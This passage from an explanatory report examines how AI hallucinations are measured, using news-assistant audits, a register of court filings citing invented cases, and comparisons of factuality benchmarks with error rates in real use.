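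There is little evidence of change over time. The BBC's own results improved somewhat between an earlier study and this one, though the EBU cautions against directly comparing the results from all 22 broadcasters with the earlier study. Developers have since replaced the models behind these assistants, so the 45% figure describes the assistants as they were in 2025. Full Fact's repeated questions produced milder results, but they covered British civic matters rather than news in 18 countries, so they don't show that the assistants have improved.

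### Court filings with invented cases

The Air Canada case came to light only because a customer sued. Registers of harm collect such cases. The best known is *AI Hallucination Cases*, which the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material in a filing, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The register doesn't attempt to cover all fake citations.

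*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the researcher's count at 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. An often-repeated count of 1,598 dates from 9 June and, according to American Legal Blogger (2026), covers cases worldwide. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the American count at the start of June as 1,058.

#### Why the count isn't a rate

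The number of cases in the register is a product of several things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share containing invented material × share of those that a court catches and the register records

Suppose lawyers and litigants submit 100,000 AI-assisted filings in one year, 1% contain an invented case, and one in ten of those is recorded in the register. That adds 100 entries. The next year they submit 300,000 such filings and only 0.5% contain an invented case, but judges have learned to check, so one in five of the faulty filings is recorded. That adds 300 entries, three times as many as the year before, although the error rate has halved.

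*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, divides the number of American cases with documented hallucinations by the roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023 and gets one per 41,000. Clio acknowledges that this counts only the errors somebody caught. The 40 million also includes cases in which nobody used AI, so the result is far lower than the error rate of AI-assisted filings.

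A better total would count only filings that AI helped write. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* estimates that in Santa Clara County, California, over a third of the complaints filed in 2026 looked as if AI had helped write them, compared with almost none in 2022. The estimate excludes debt-collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. The researchers adjusted their detectors using filings from Charlotin's register, which they could be confident involved AI, and looked for complaints that resembled these filings more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT.

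The adjustment was necessary because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Suppose a court received 10,000 complaints and caught five with invented citations. The known error rate among AI-assisted complaints would be 0.5% if AI helped write 10% of the 10,000, but about 0.05% if it helped write 98%. The rate would be uncertain by a factor of about ten even if the court had caught every error.

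#### What the register can't compare

The register is also a poor guide to which tool is safest. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October, and only 117 named a tool. About 57 mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model and 14 mentioned Claude. Without knowing how many lawyers use each tool, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT invents cases more often or has more users.

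The register also does not measure how often the tools are wrong, because lawyers can catch errors before they file. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which leading retrieval-based legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Vaquill counts only 30 to 40 lawyer entries that name a product sold to lawyers. That count is low partly because some entries omit the tool's name, and presumably also because lawyers discard many false answers.

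People without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries and 64% of a British list that reached 100 entries in October. Lawyers make up 18% of the British list. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that these shares don't show who makes errors more often. People without lawyers may use AI more, check it less or file more documents in the courts that publish such decisions.

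#### A falling count

The register's quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, and the fourth quarter's count was 117 by 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If AI-assisted filing is still growing and courts are no worse at catching errors than before, the rate per filing has fallen faster than the count, so the trend is reasonable evidence of improvement.

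Some of the fall is probably due to delays in recording cases, however. The register listed 1,455 cases on 17 May. Robert's figures imply that by November it held about 1,630 decisions from before that date, assuming that the quarters follow the date of decision and that cases are spread evenly within them. That would mean Charlotin added about 175 of these decisions after 17 May. The counts for the most recent quarters are likely to grow in the same way, so the 117 in particular isn't good evidence of a collapse.

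The kind of error may be changing too. HalluHard found that search reduces invented sources much more than it reduces misreported ones. A judge can discover that a case doesn't exist by looking it up, but has to read a real case to see that a lawyer's tool has misdescribed it. If errors shift from invented sources to misreported ones, the count of detected errors will fall by more than the true number.

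Charlotin concludes that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". Lee, who had expected better technology to solve the problem by now, still considers it significant. They could both be right, since a small share of a very large number of filings is enough to take up a lot of judges' time.

### Whether benchmarks pick the right model

A benchmark that ranks models in the same order as their error rates in real use can help a company choose the best one, even if it doesn't predict the exact rates. OpenAI's GPT-5 charts allow a small check of this, because they show results for the same four models on real traffic and on public benchmarks, including LongFact-Concepts, which is one part of LongFact. The models had search for the traffic figures but not for the benchmark figures.

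| Model | Wrong claims in traffic | Answers with a major error in traffic | LongFact-Concepts | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 0.8% | 6.9% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 5.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |

Of the six possible pairs among the four models, FActScore ranks four in the same order as the share of wrong claims in traffic. LongFact-Concepts ranks only three in that order, which is no better than chance. Both benchmarks rate GPT-4o as far more accurate than o3, but the two models had almost the same share of wrong claims in traffic. A company that chose GPT-4o over GPT-5 with reasoning because of GPT-4o's 0.9% error rate on LongFact-Concepts would have got nearly three times as many wrong claims in everyday use.

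Search could account for much of the disagreement. A model that recalls facts poorly but searches well would do badly in the last two columns and better in real use. With search on, o3's FActScore rate fell from 24.2% to 5.7%. Four models from one developer are also far too few to measure a correlation precisely, and some of the differences on LongFact-Concepts are small enough to be chance.

Benchmark rankings also differ. Gemini 3 Pro had the best launch score on Google's FACTS suite and led the AA-Omniscience index, but on Vectara's summarization test it hallucinated four times as often as the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The three tests use different tasks, graders and definitions of an error, so their results can differ without any of them being faulty. A company should give most weight to the test closest to its own use.

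Two benchmarks can agree without either one predicting errors in real use. If both use short factual questions without search, they tend to rank models alike whether or not either resembles a customer's conversation. They may also share a grader that favours the same style of answer. Comparing a benchmark with graded answers from real use is more useful, and the comparison has to include the models that the company is seriously considering.

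A benchmark's results can correlate well overall with errors in real use even if its ranking of the best models is useless. Suppose a benchmark ranks ten models, and 42 of the 45 pairs (93%) are in the same order as in real use. If the three reversed pairs are all among the best four models, the benchmark gets only three of those models' six pairs right, which is no better than chance. It would help a company eliminate bad models but not choose between the good ones, which is usually the decision the company has to make.

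The airline can use public benchmarks to draw up a shortlist and compare the last two or three models on its own customers' questions. The cheapest method is to take a random sample of logged questions, put each one to every model, and have refund clerks grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them. This works for opening questions but not for follow-ups, because a customer's second message depends on the first reply.

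To include whole conversations, the airline could send a small, randomly chosen share of customers to the new model and grade samples from both groups. Detecting a difference between 4% and 6% would take about 1,860 graded conversations for each model, the same number as for two independent quarterly tests. Complaints would be easier to collect, but they have the same flaw as the court register, because a customer who is wrongly told that the deadline has passed, and believes it, has no reason to complain.
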